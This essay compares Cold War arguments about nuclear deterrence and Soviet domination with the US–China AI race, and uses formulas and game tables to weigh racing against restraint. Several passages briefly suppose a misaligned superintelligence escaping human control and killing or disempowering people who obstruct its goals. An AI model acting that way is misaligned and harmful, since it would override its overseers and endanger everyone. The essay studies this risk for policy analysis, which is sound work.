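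Nobody knows how to estimate *a*, partly because nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. But any estimate of *a* should be consistent with the estimate of the value gap. If small differences in values are enough to ruin a future, a misaligned AI will almost certainly ruin it. Someone who expects an AI with unintended goals to create a good world, but a Chinese government to create a nearly worthless one, needs to explain why the humans would do worse.

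## The Cold War argument over Soviet domination and nuclear war

During the Cold War, Western philosophers argued over whether Soviet domination would be worse than nuclear war. Anti-communists said "better dead than red", and some supporters of disarmament answered "better red than dead". Both slogans spread in the 1950s, as the superpowers tested hydrogen bombs. West Germans had their own versions, *lieber tot als rot* and *lieber rot als tot*.

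*Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986) pointed out that no actual policy offered a choice between the two outcomes, although the slogans suggest one. Every policy carried some chance of war and some chance of domination, so people had to decide how much more of one risk to accept in return for less of the other. The argument about racing China involves the same kind of trade-off.

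### Bertrand Russell changes his mind

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell held both positions at different times. In October 1945, he wrote that he would prefer atomic war to "the universal domination of a government having the evil characteristics of the Nazis". He wanted the Western powers to form a confederation and make the Soviet Union join it, by war if necessary.

*Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) describes the reasoning as utilitarian. By this reasoning, a war between two nuclear powers was likely sooner or later once the Soviet Union had the bomb, and a short war while only the United States had the bomb would kill fewer people.

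In November 1948, Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that the West had three choices if Soviet aggression continued. It could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards with terrible losses, or submit, which he called "unutterably unthinkable". The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell wanted only to threaten war and most hoped for a fourth outcome, in which Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. Perkins also thinks Russell expected the threat to work without a war.

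Lackey replies that an ultimatum demanding that a country give up its sovereignty is hardly different from a decision to attack it. Russell may have hoped for peace, but when an interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he would have used the bombs, he said he would, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Russell also had his facts wrong about American nuclear strength. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and no more than 50 in 1948, and a military report the next year concluded that even 100 accurately placed bombs wouldn't stop the Red Army from advancing west. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey thinks a preventive war would have massacred Russian civilians and ended with the Soviet occupation of Western Europe. The size of the stockpile was secret, and Russell had relied on what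 he called "some people who knew". Anyone who wants to act before a rival catches up faces the same difficulty. People who compare American and Chinese AI, for example, do so without seeing either country's unreleased models.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and by 1954 both superpowers had exploded hydrogen bombs. By the late 1950s, Russell thought submission would be better than nuclear war. In a passage quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, he said his aim had always been to prevent a war between two sides that could each cause a worldwide disaster. He thought this required new methods now that both sides had the weapons.

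Russell's values had probably changed less than his estimate of what a war would do. In another 1948 article, which Blitz analyses, he already ranked a Russian victory above an inconclusive war that might lead to another. Of the four outcomes he considered, his first choice was an agreement to divide the world and his second was an early war that America won. Once both sides had hydrogen bombs, an American victory no longer seemed possible.

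In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), Russell compared the superpowers to two young men who drive towards each other at high speed to see who will swerve first. In this game, called Chicken, each driver most wants to hold firm while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who knows that the other won't swerve should therefore swerve. But Lackey points out that a driver known to be sensible gives the other a reason to hold firm.

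### Sidney Hook's reply

Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist, emphasized this drawback when he debated Russell in 1958 in the *New Leader*, an anti-communist magazine. He argued that survival isn't the highest value and that a free people may risk annihilation to avoid slavery. But he didn't expect annihilation. He thought Soviet leaders wouldn't attack if they believed the West would fight, so willingness to take the risk made both war and surrender less likely. If they heard that the West would rather give in, they would have no reason to compromise.

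Each man made the other sound more extreme than he was. In *Trafalgar Square*, a chapter of his autobiography, Russell recalled that Hook thought the end of the human race would be better than Russian rule over the world. Russell left out Hook's prediction that firmness would prevent both. Hook titled one of his replies "Bertrand Russell Retreats", according to a catalogue record in the Russell Archives. But Russell wanted disarmament and a movement to abolish war, and The Harvard Crimson found no passage in his 1959 book that advocated surrender.

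In a symposium, Hook (1962) also rejected the idea that war and surrender were the only choices. He called it "patently absurd" because the balance of terror was already a third possibility and could last until both sides agreed to inspected disarmament. He warned that if the West disarmed alone, it might end up "both Red and Dead".

Hook's case depended partly on how long Soviet rule would last. People in occupied Europe had been able to resist Hitler because free countries could still help them, but Hook argued that no free countries would be left under worldwide communist rule. The secret police would organise a false resistance to trap real opponents, and a government with the only nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any town that sheltered them.

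In the 1940s, the American diplomat George Kennan had given some support to Hook's prediction. Kennan thought Soviet leaders were in no hurry to take risks, because they believed history would bring them victory anyway. But he warned that threats could leave Moscow unable to back down without losing prestige. Firmness therefore makes war less likely only if the other side has an acceptable way out.

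McMahan later questioned whether a free people's willingness to die for freedom justifies the risk. Someone may be ready to die for their country because they expect others to live on in it, so it doesn't follow that everyone should be ready to risk everyone's death. He added that people who preferred death to Soviet rule could still choose it, while a nuclear war would give no choice to those who preferred to live. This is a good answer to anyone who defends the gamble in the name of liberty. But Hook could reply that the gamble reduced the risk of war, and testing that claim requires comparing the probabilities.

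### Jaspers and Schell on what would be lost

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers treated the two dangers as almost equal. In *The Future of Mankind*, first published in German in 1958, he described the atomic bomb as a total threat to human life and totalitarianism as a total threat to any life worth living. He thought people might have to risk humanity's existence to preserve freedom, but he didn't think a calculation could tell them when to do so. He hoped they would learn to think differently about politics before they had to decide.

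Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, answered this view in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He argued that extinction is different in kind from any other disaster because it would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future generations from being born. In his view, freedom and justice matter only while there are people to enjoy them, so nobody can protect them by ending humanity. People living under tyranny can at least hope to change it. Schell concluded that we should treat even a risk of extinction as seriously as if it were certain, because humanity could not recover from it.

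Like other arguments about what survivors could still change, this is less convincing against a tyranny that could never end.

Treating a risk of extinction as a certainty also goes too far. Every policy carried some risk of extinction, including disarmament, since a disarmed country might rearm in a crisis. If a 1% risk and a 20% risk both count as certain extinction, there is no reason to prefer the safer policy. Schell's point about future generations justifies giving extinction great weight, but not infinite weight.

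### Kavka and Lackey on the probabilities

In the 1980s, the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Douglas Lackey asked whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons or give them up unilaterally. Both reasoned as utilitarians but reached opposite conclusions.

Kavka saw this as a choice between a smaller risk of a greater disaster, nuclear war, and a larger risk of a lesser one, Soviet domination. He gave no percentages because he thought nobody had reliable ones, but he thought people could still judge which disaster was worse and which was more likely. His Disaster Avoidance Principle is to choose, in that situation, the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster. He judged war under deterrence less likely than domination after disarmament, so he favoured deterrence.

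McMahan objected that this comparison leaves out two other risks. The United States might fall under Soviet domination even if it kept its weapons, and a war might happen even if it gave them up. In this invented example, Kavka's judgement is correct, since 10% is less than 12%, but disarmament has the lower overall chance of disaster.

| Outcome | If the US keeps its weapons | If the US disarms alone |
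|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 10% | 1% |
| Soviet domination | 5% | 12% |
| Either disaster | 15% | 13% |

McMahan instead proposed that a policy is better if it reduces the chance of the much worse disaster without raising the chance of the lesser one by significantly more, provided it has no other serious drawbacks. He thought disarmament met this test because, without American missiles, the Soviet Union would have little reason to strike first, and an accidental Soviet launch couldn't lead to American retaliation. He also thought strong conventional forces could still defend the country.

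Lackey judged policies mainly by the number of people they could be expected to kill. In *Immoral Risks* (1985), he restated his argument from three years earlier. He argued that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least 15 times as many people as a Soviet attack on a disarmed United States. Deterrence was therefore better only if it made nuclear war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a Soviet attack would be after disarmament. If a disarmed country had a 15% chance of being attacked, for example, deterrence had to keep the chance of war below 1%, and Lackey didn't believe it was that safe.

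Kavka and Lackey could have agreed on every probability and still disagreed about whether to disarm. Suppose deterrence has a 5% chance of ending in war, and disarmament has a 20% chance of ending in Soviet domination after a limited nuclear attack. Kavka would choose deterrence, because 5% is less than 20%. Lackey would choose disarmament, because the expected number of deaths is nearly four times as high under deterrence.

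Kavka's rule doesn't account for how much worse one disaster is than the other, so it works best when they are about equally bad. Lackey's count of deaths gives little weight to the loss of freedom, though he considered nuclear blackmail in his longer work. Most people would want to count both deaths and the loss of freedom, which requires the rough numbers that Kavka thought nobody had.

Both sides also considered policies between the two extremes. Kavka thought the best kind of deterrence was minimum deterrence, with far fewer weapons than the superpowers had. McMahan argued only that disarmament was better than current policy, and accepted that a small arsenal meant solely to prevent a nuclear attack might be better still.

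Lackey later argued that deterrence endangered people who had never agreed to the risk. The five countries that practised it had only a third of the world's people, but the smoke from a nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions elsewhere. Most of the governments of those people couldn't impose a similar risk in return.

### What happened next

The Soviet Union never conquered Western Europe, and the superpowers never fought a nuclear war. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

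Hook's supporters can say that the West stayed firm and avoided both Soviet domination and nuclear war, as he predicted. Russell's supporters can reply that Soviet rule turned out to be temporary, so submission wouldn't have been the permanent loss Hook feared. But the Soviet Union had richer and freer rivals, so its collapse doesn't show that a worldwide Soviet empire would also have fallen.

Nuclear war also came close several times. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later Soviet accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged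 that it was a false alarm.

According to Weiner (2023), people usually tell such stories as evidence that deterrence fails safely, because someone sensible steps in. But she also presents the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's explanation that the world was lucky. If so, the absence of war is weaker evidence that the policy was wise than it seems.

The absence of nuclear war so far is only weak evidence that the annual risk is low. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, treats the risk of nuclear war as a probability per year and dates the era of deterrence from 1955. If the risk is constant, the chance of getting through the 71 years to 2026 without a war is about 93% at a risk of 0.1% a year and 49% at 1% a year. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by only about two to one.

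Surviving the Cold War doesn't show that risking nuclear war was wise, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that it was wise to play. Survival is even weaker evidence if a nuclear war could have ended humanity, because nobody would have been left to record the failure.

The long peace can also make people overconfident. Rendall and colleagues say that governments act as if deterrence will work forever, although it is almost certain to fail eventually. Lackey doubted that anyone could honestly expect deterrence to last 10,000 years without a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues worry that an early success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent in the same way.

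### How the AI race is similar

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, compare the AI race with the Cold War. They recall that the slogan "Better dead than Red" meant defeat was worse than risking nuclear war. They fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind a rival. If several countries did this, they say, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

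Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" remark resembles the old slogan because it leaves no reason to ask how large the other risk is.

McMahan noticed that people's views on nuclear weapons tended to depend on which danger they feared more. Opponents of the weapons described the horrors of war and played down the Soviet threat, while supporters stressed Soviet tyranny and said that people could survive a nuclear war. The AI debate is similar. Trump calls the risk of losing control a hoax, and some critics of racing say very little about Chinese rule.

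Lackey's point about who bears the risk also applies to AI. A misaligned superintelligence built in the United States or China could kill everyone, and about four-fifths of the world's people live in neither country.

### How it is different

Nuclear deterrence worked without anyone using the weapons. Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) used this fact to argue that it can be right to intend something that would be wrong to do. If a threat to retaliate prevents an attack, nobody has to carry out the threat. A country can't win a race to superintelligence in the same way, because it has to build and run the dangerous system.

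Hook's argument is weaker when applied to AI. Soviet leaders could respond to Western firmness by not attacking, but a misaligned AI won't become safer because Americans are determined to beat China. Firmness would help only if it persuaded China to hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose something closer to Cold War deterrence, in which each country would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a dominant AI. That could stop either country from winning the race, but sabotage between nuclear powers could itself lead to war.

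A misaligned AI would also harm the country that built it, even if no enemy retaliated, whereas a nuclear arsenal endangered its owner mainly through accidents and the other side's weapons. Both governments should therefore want to stop any reckless AI project, including their own, if they believe in the danger. But many politicians still doubt that AI could escape human control, whereas everyone in the Cold War knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

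The same difference makes restraint by one country less effective. Lackey could argue that American disarmament would prevent the worst kind of war, because a full exchange requires two nuclear powers. But if the United States stopped building advanced AI and China continued, a Chinese accident could kill as many people as an American one, so Lackey's factor of 15 has no counterpart in AI. The case for unilateral restraint in AI is therefore weaker than the case for unilateral disarmament was, unless American restraint also slows China down.

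Schell's argument, however, applies better to AI than it did to nuclear weapons. McMahan reported that most scientists thought a nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. Survivors could rebuild, however terrible their losses. If people stood in the way of a superintelligence's goals, it might leave no survivors, or leave them with no control over their future.

AI could also make Hook's fear more realistic. Soviet rule ended when enough soldiers, officials and party leaders stopped defending it, so its collapse is weaker evidence about how long a regime would last if it had replaced such people with obedient AI.

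## How different estimates change the answer

McMahan's point that every nuclear weapons policy carries some chance of each disaster also holds for AI policy. A short formula can use those chances to compare racing with restraint. Nobody can measure its inputs well, so it can't settle the argument, but it shows what someone has to believe to favour either side.

### The break-even value gap

On the same scale as before, a loss of control is worth 0, a US-led future is worth 1 and a China-led future is worth 1 − *g*, where *g* is the value gap. The value of a policy is then:

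(1 − chance of losing control) × (1 − chance that China leads × *g*)

Suppose racing leaves a 30% chance of losing control and a 10% chance that China leads. Restraint cuts the chance of losing control to 20% but raises China's chance of leading to 40%. If the value gap is 20%, racing is worth 0.686 and restraint 0.736, so restraint is better. If the gap is 60%, racing is worth 0.658 and restraint 0.608, so racing is better.

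To find where the answer changes, let racing have a risk *r* of losing control and a chance *p* that China leads, and let restraint have a risk *s* and a chance *q*. The two policies are equal when (1 − *r*)(1 − *pg*) = (1 − *s*)(1 − *qg*), which gives:

*g* = (*r* − *s*) / [(1 − *s*)*q* − (1 − *r*)*p*]

The break-even value gap is the risk that racing adds, divided by the extra chance, under restraint, of a future in which humans keep control and China leads. In the example, this is 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%. Racing is the better choice for anyone who thinks the gap is larger than that, and otherwise restraint is better.

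The table applies the formula to other estimates of the risk. In every row, restraint raises China's chance of leading from 10% to 40%.

| Chance of losing control if racing | Chance with restraint | Break-even value gap | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | Trump, who calls the danger a hoax |
| 5% | 3% | 7% | People who think AI is fairly easy to control |
| 10% | 5% | 17% | Amodei, if restraint would halve the risk |
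| 30% | 20% | 40% | People who take both dangers seriously |
| 50% | 10% | 129% | Carlsmith's example |
| 60% | 30% | 125% | Pessimists who think restraint would halve the risk |
| 75% | 7% | 196% | Greenblatt's two extremes |
| 98% | 10% | 246% | Yudkowsky and Soares, if everyone stopped |

A break-even gap above 100% means that racing is better only if a China-led future would be worse than a loss of control.

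Few of these people have given both numbers that the formula needs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, reports that Amodei and Musk have each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. However, the 5% in Amodei's row is only an illustration, as are both figures for Yudkowsky and Soares.

Greenblatt's row overstates the case for restraint, because racing would account for only part of the difference between 7% and 75%. But it wouldn't have to account for much of the difference to support restraint. If racing raised the 7% to 16%, the break-even gap would be about 30%, and if it raised it to 38%, the gap would be 100%.

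The result in the last row depends on everyone stopping. If only the United States stopped and the risk stayed at 98%, the break-even gap would be zero, so racing would be better at any positive value gap. But racing would gain only 0.6 points even if a China-led future were worth nothing.

Aschenbrenner's view doesn't fit in the table, because he expects racing to reduce the risk by buying time for safety work. If he is right, the United States should race even if the two futures are equally good.

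The formula can also show how much risk a given value gap would justify. If restraint carries a 20% risk of losing control, and China's chance of leading changes as before, the gaps of 6% to 52% in the earlier table of ethical views would justify between 1 and 13 extra percentage points of risk from racing. A gap near 100%, which Bessent's remarks imply, would justify racing until the total risk of losing control reached about 47%.

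### Which estimates matter most

The effect of restraint on who leads matters as much as its effect on safety. This table gives the break-even gap for different estimates of both effects, assuming China has a 10% chance of leading if the United States races.

| Restraint cuts the risk | China's chance rises to 20% | Rises to 40% | Rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 3% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
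| From 10% to 5% | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| From 30% to 20% | 111% | 40% | 24% |
| From 60% to 30% | 300% | 125% | 79% |

This is why someone can consistently support a short delay and oppose a long pause. Suppose Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cut the risk from 10% to 8% and raise China's chance of leading from 10% to 12%. The break-even gap would be 98%, so nearly everyone should support the delay. A pause of several years might cut the risk to 5% but raise China's chance to 60%, which would make the break-even gap 10%. A person who puts the value gap at 30% should want the delay but not the pause.

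If safety laws delay the United States by only the few days that Scott Alexander estimated, China's chance of leading barely changes, and almost any improvement in safety justifies the delay.

The break-even gap also depends on the overall level of risk. A cut of 10 percentage points gives a gap of 34% if the risk falls from 15% to 5%, but 100% if it falls from 80% to 70%. The gap is larger when the risk is high because there are fewer futures in which it matters which country led.

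### When each country can choose

The formula treats China's behaviour as a matter of chance, but China can also respond to what the United States does. Carlsmith's example allows for this with a game in which the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country rushes alone, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither does.

Let an order led by one's own country be worth 1 and one led by the rival be worth *v*. Rushing while the rival holds back is worth 0.5. If the value of the order after a joint slowdown is halfway between the other two, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. This is more than 0.5 when *v* is above about 0.11, which corresponds to the value gap of 89% given earlier.

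Placing the value of a shared order midway between that of a rival-led order and one's own is a guess. If the shared order were no better than one led by the rival, *v* would have to be above 0.56 for mutual restraint to be better. If it were as good as one's own, mutual restraint would always be better.

The next table gives the value of each outcome to the United States if a Chinese-led order is worth half as much as an American one. Carlsmith gives no figure for each country's chance of being first if both rush, so the table uses an assumed even chance.

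| | China holds back | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| **United States rushes** | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If China holds back, the United States does better to hold back too. If China rushes, it does better to rush.

China has an even stronger reason to prefer mutual restraint in this game, because its own project is more dangerous. Rushing alone is worth only 0.4 to China, while mutual restraint is worth at least 0.45, even if China sees no value in an American-led order. But China will recognize this only if it knows that its project is careless.

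### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint can't last without outside enforcement, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit each alone, so each does better to hunt the stag if the other does, and a rabbit otherwise.

Carlsmith's game is a stag hunt as long as *v* is above 0.11. Below that, rushing is better even when the rival holds back, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute over which game the two countries are playing is therefore partly about the value gap.

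Katzke and Futerman's "trust dilemma" is another name for the stag hunt. They assume that a state sees domination by its rival as being as bad as extinction, which makes *v* zero. With Carlsmith's numbers, that would produce a prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion can still hold if mutual restraint leaves each country secure and independent, because restraint would then be worth more than the midpoint.

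Even in a stag hunt, each side has to trust the other. With the values in the table, the United States should hold back only if it sees at least a 46% chance that China will too. That threshold falls to 23% if a Chinese-led order is worth 0.8 and rises to 84% if it is worth 0.2. Even when mutual restraint is still the best outcome, a large value gap can make it too risky to attempt without good inspections.

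Inspections may miss violations. Carlsmith points out that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining a treaty that banned it. He worries about a similar secret race for better algorithms, even under a treaty that limits chips.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes the two games differently. It responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks no deal can work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash says building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that holds back can't retaliate.

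In the post's model, nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains and the other loses. The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk of doom is high enough that a country wouldn't want to build even if its rival held back. That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

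On the scale used here, a country whose rival holds back should build superintelligence only if its chance of keeping control is higher than the value of a world without superintelligence. The 9 to 1 ratio puts this value at 0.9. People who expect enormous benefits from superintelligence would set it much lower and accept more risk. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that leaders might be among them, since a safe superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

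The post correctly says that how bad losing is doesn't affect where this line falls, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But it does affect how much trust a deal needs. Suppose the risk of doom is 20%, and doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, it has to be at least 71% sure. So Ash is wrong about the 50% but right that fear of losing makes a deal harder.

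*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also considers the effect of one country having a lead. It assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if the winner paused. If the two countries are level and fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, its formulas imply that both should race when the value gap is above 39% and both should pause when it is below 10%. Between those thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each does best by doing what the other does. If they are less sure, the thresholds rise to 57% and 32%, because speeding up does less to guarantee victory.

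A clear lead can also result in what the paper calls "subversion". Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if neither country hurries. If the value gap is between 22% and 43%, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, but the follower should race to overtake it. Pausing wouldn't persuade the follower to pause too, so the leader would still need an agreement or some other way to slow its rival.

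A "deadlock" is worse than a prisoner's dilemma because both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used payoffs like these for each round of a game. Mutual safety had the higher overall payoff only when the risk of losing everything at the end could exceed about 13%. Governments that put the risk near zero may see the AI race as a deadlock.

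The answer also depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to a game of many rounds, any of which may bring AGI. Suppose a country would gain 4 points by racing at the moment AGI arrived, after subtracting the shared risk. If the chance of AGI is 5% each round, a steady pace has to be worth only about 0.2 points more per round than racing to keep both countries cautious. If the chance is 80%, it has to be worth 16 points more. On these assumptions, an agreement is much easier to sustain while AGI still seems some way off.

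### What the formula leaves out

The break-even formula assumes that the risk of losing control depends on the policy but not on who leads. But American restraint might make only American projects safer. If a Chinese lead carries a 30% risk whatever the United States does, the break-even gap in the first example falls from 40% to 29%. If Chinese developers are more careless and the risk is 50%, the gap falls to zero, and the United States should race even if both futures would be equally good. This possibility is the strongest argument against the United States slowing down alone, and better safety practices in China would weaken it.

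War could change the result in the other direction, because a race could provoke a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues think this would be especially likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. Suppose racing raises the chance of nuclear war from 2% to 7%, and such a war would destroy 60% of the future's value. The break-even gap in the first example then rises from 40% to 48%. But restraint can also risk war, especially if countries plan to enforce it by attacking each other's data centres.

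Allowing for partial leads changes the answer more. The formula counts every loss of American advantage as a China-led transition, but restraint might only shorten the American lead. Suppose restraint leaves China's chance of leading at 10% but adds a 30% chance of a narrow American lead, which would reduce the future's value by 5%. In the first example, restraint is then the better choice even at value gaps far above 100%. This could change if the narrower lead made the rest of the race more reckless.

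Some people don't accept that a country should choose the policy with the higher expected value. Carlsmith says a country might drop out of the race because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who discussed the fear that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, that rules out any risk of extinction, however small. Physicists calculated that the danger was very small, and the test went ahead.

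People who are unsure about the inputs should weigh each case by its probability and by how much is at stake, not just pick the most likely one. Suppose restraint cuts the risk from 5% to 3% if AI is easy to control, and from 60% to 30% if it is hard to control. As before, restraint raises China's chance of leading from 10% to 40%, and the value gap is 30%. Racing is then better by about 7 points if control is easy, but restraint is better by about 23 points if control is hard. Someone should therefore favor racing only if they are at least 77% sure that control is easy.

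Disagreement between governments is harder to deal with, because cooperation in a stag hunt fails if one side doesn't believe in the risk and rushes regardless. If China rushed, the United States would get 0.20 by holding back and 0.35 by rushing, so it would rush too. If it could convince China of the danger and both held back, it would get 0.675. Persuading China would therefore add 0.325 to the United States' payoff, more than twice the 0.15 it would gain by rushing in response. This assumes that the United States believes in the danger too.
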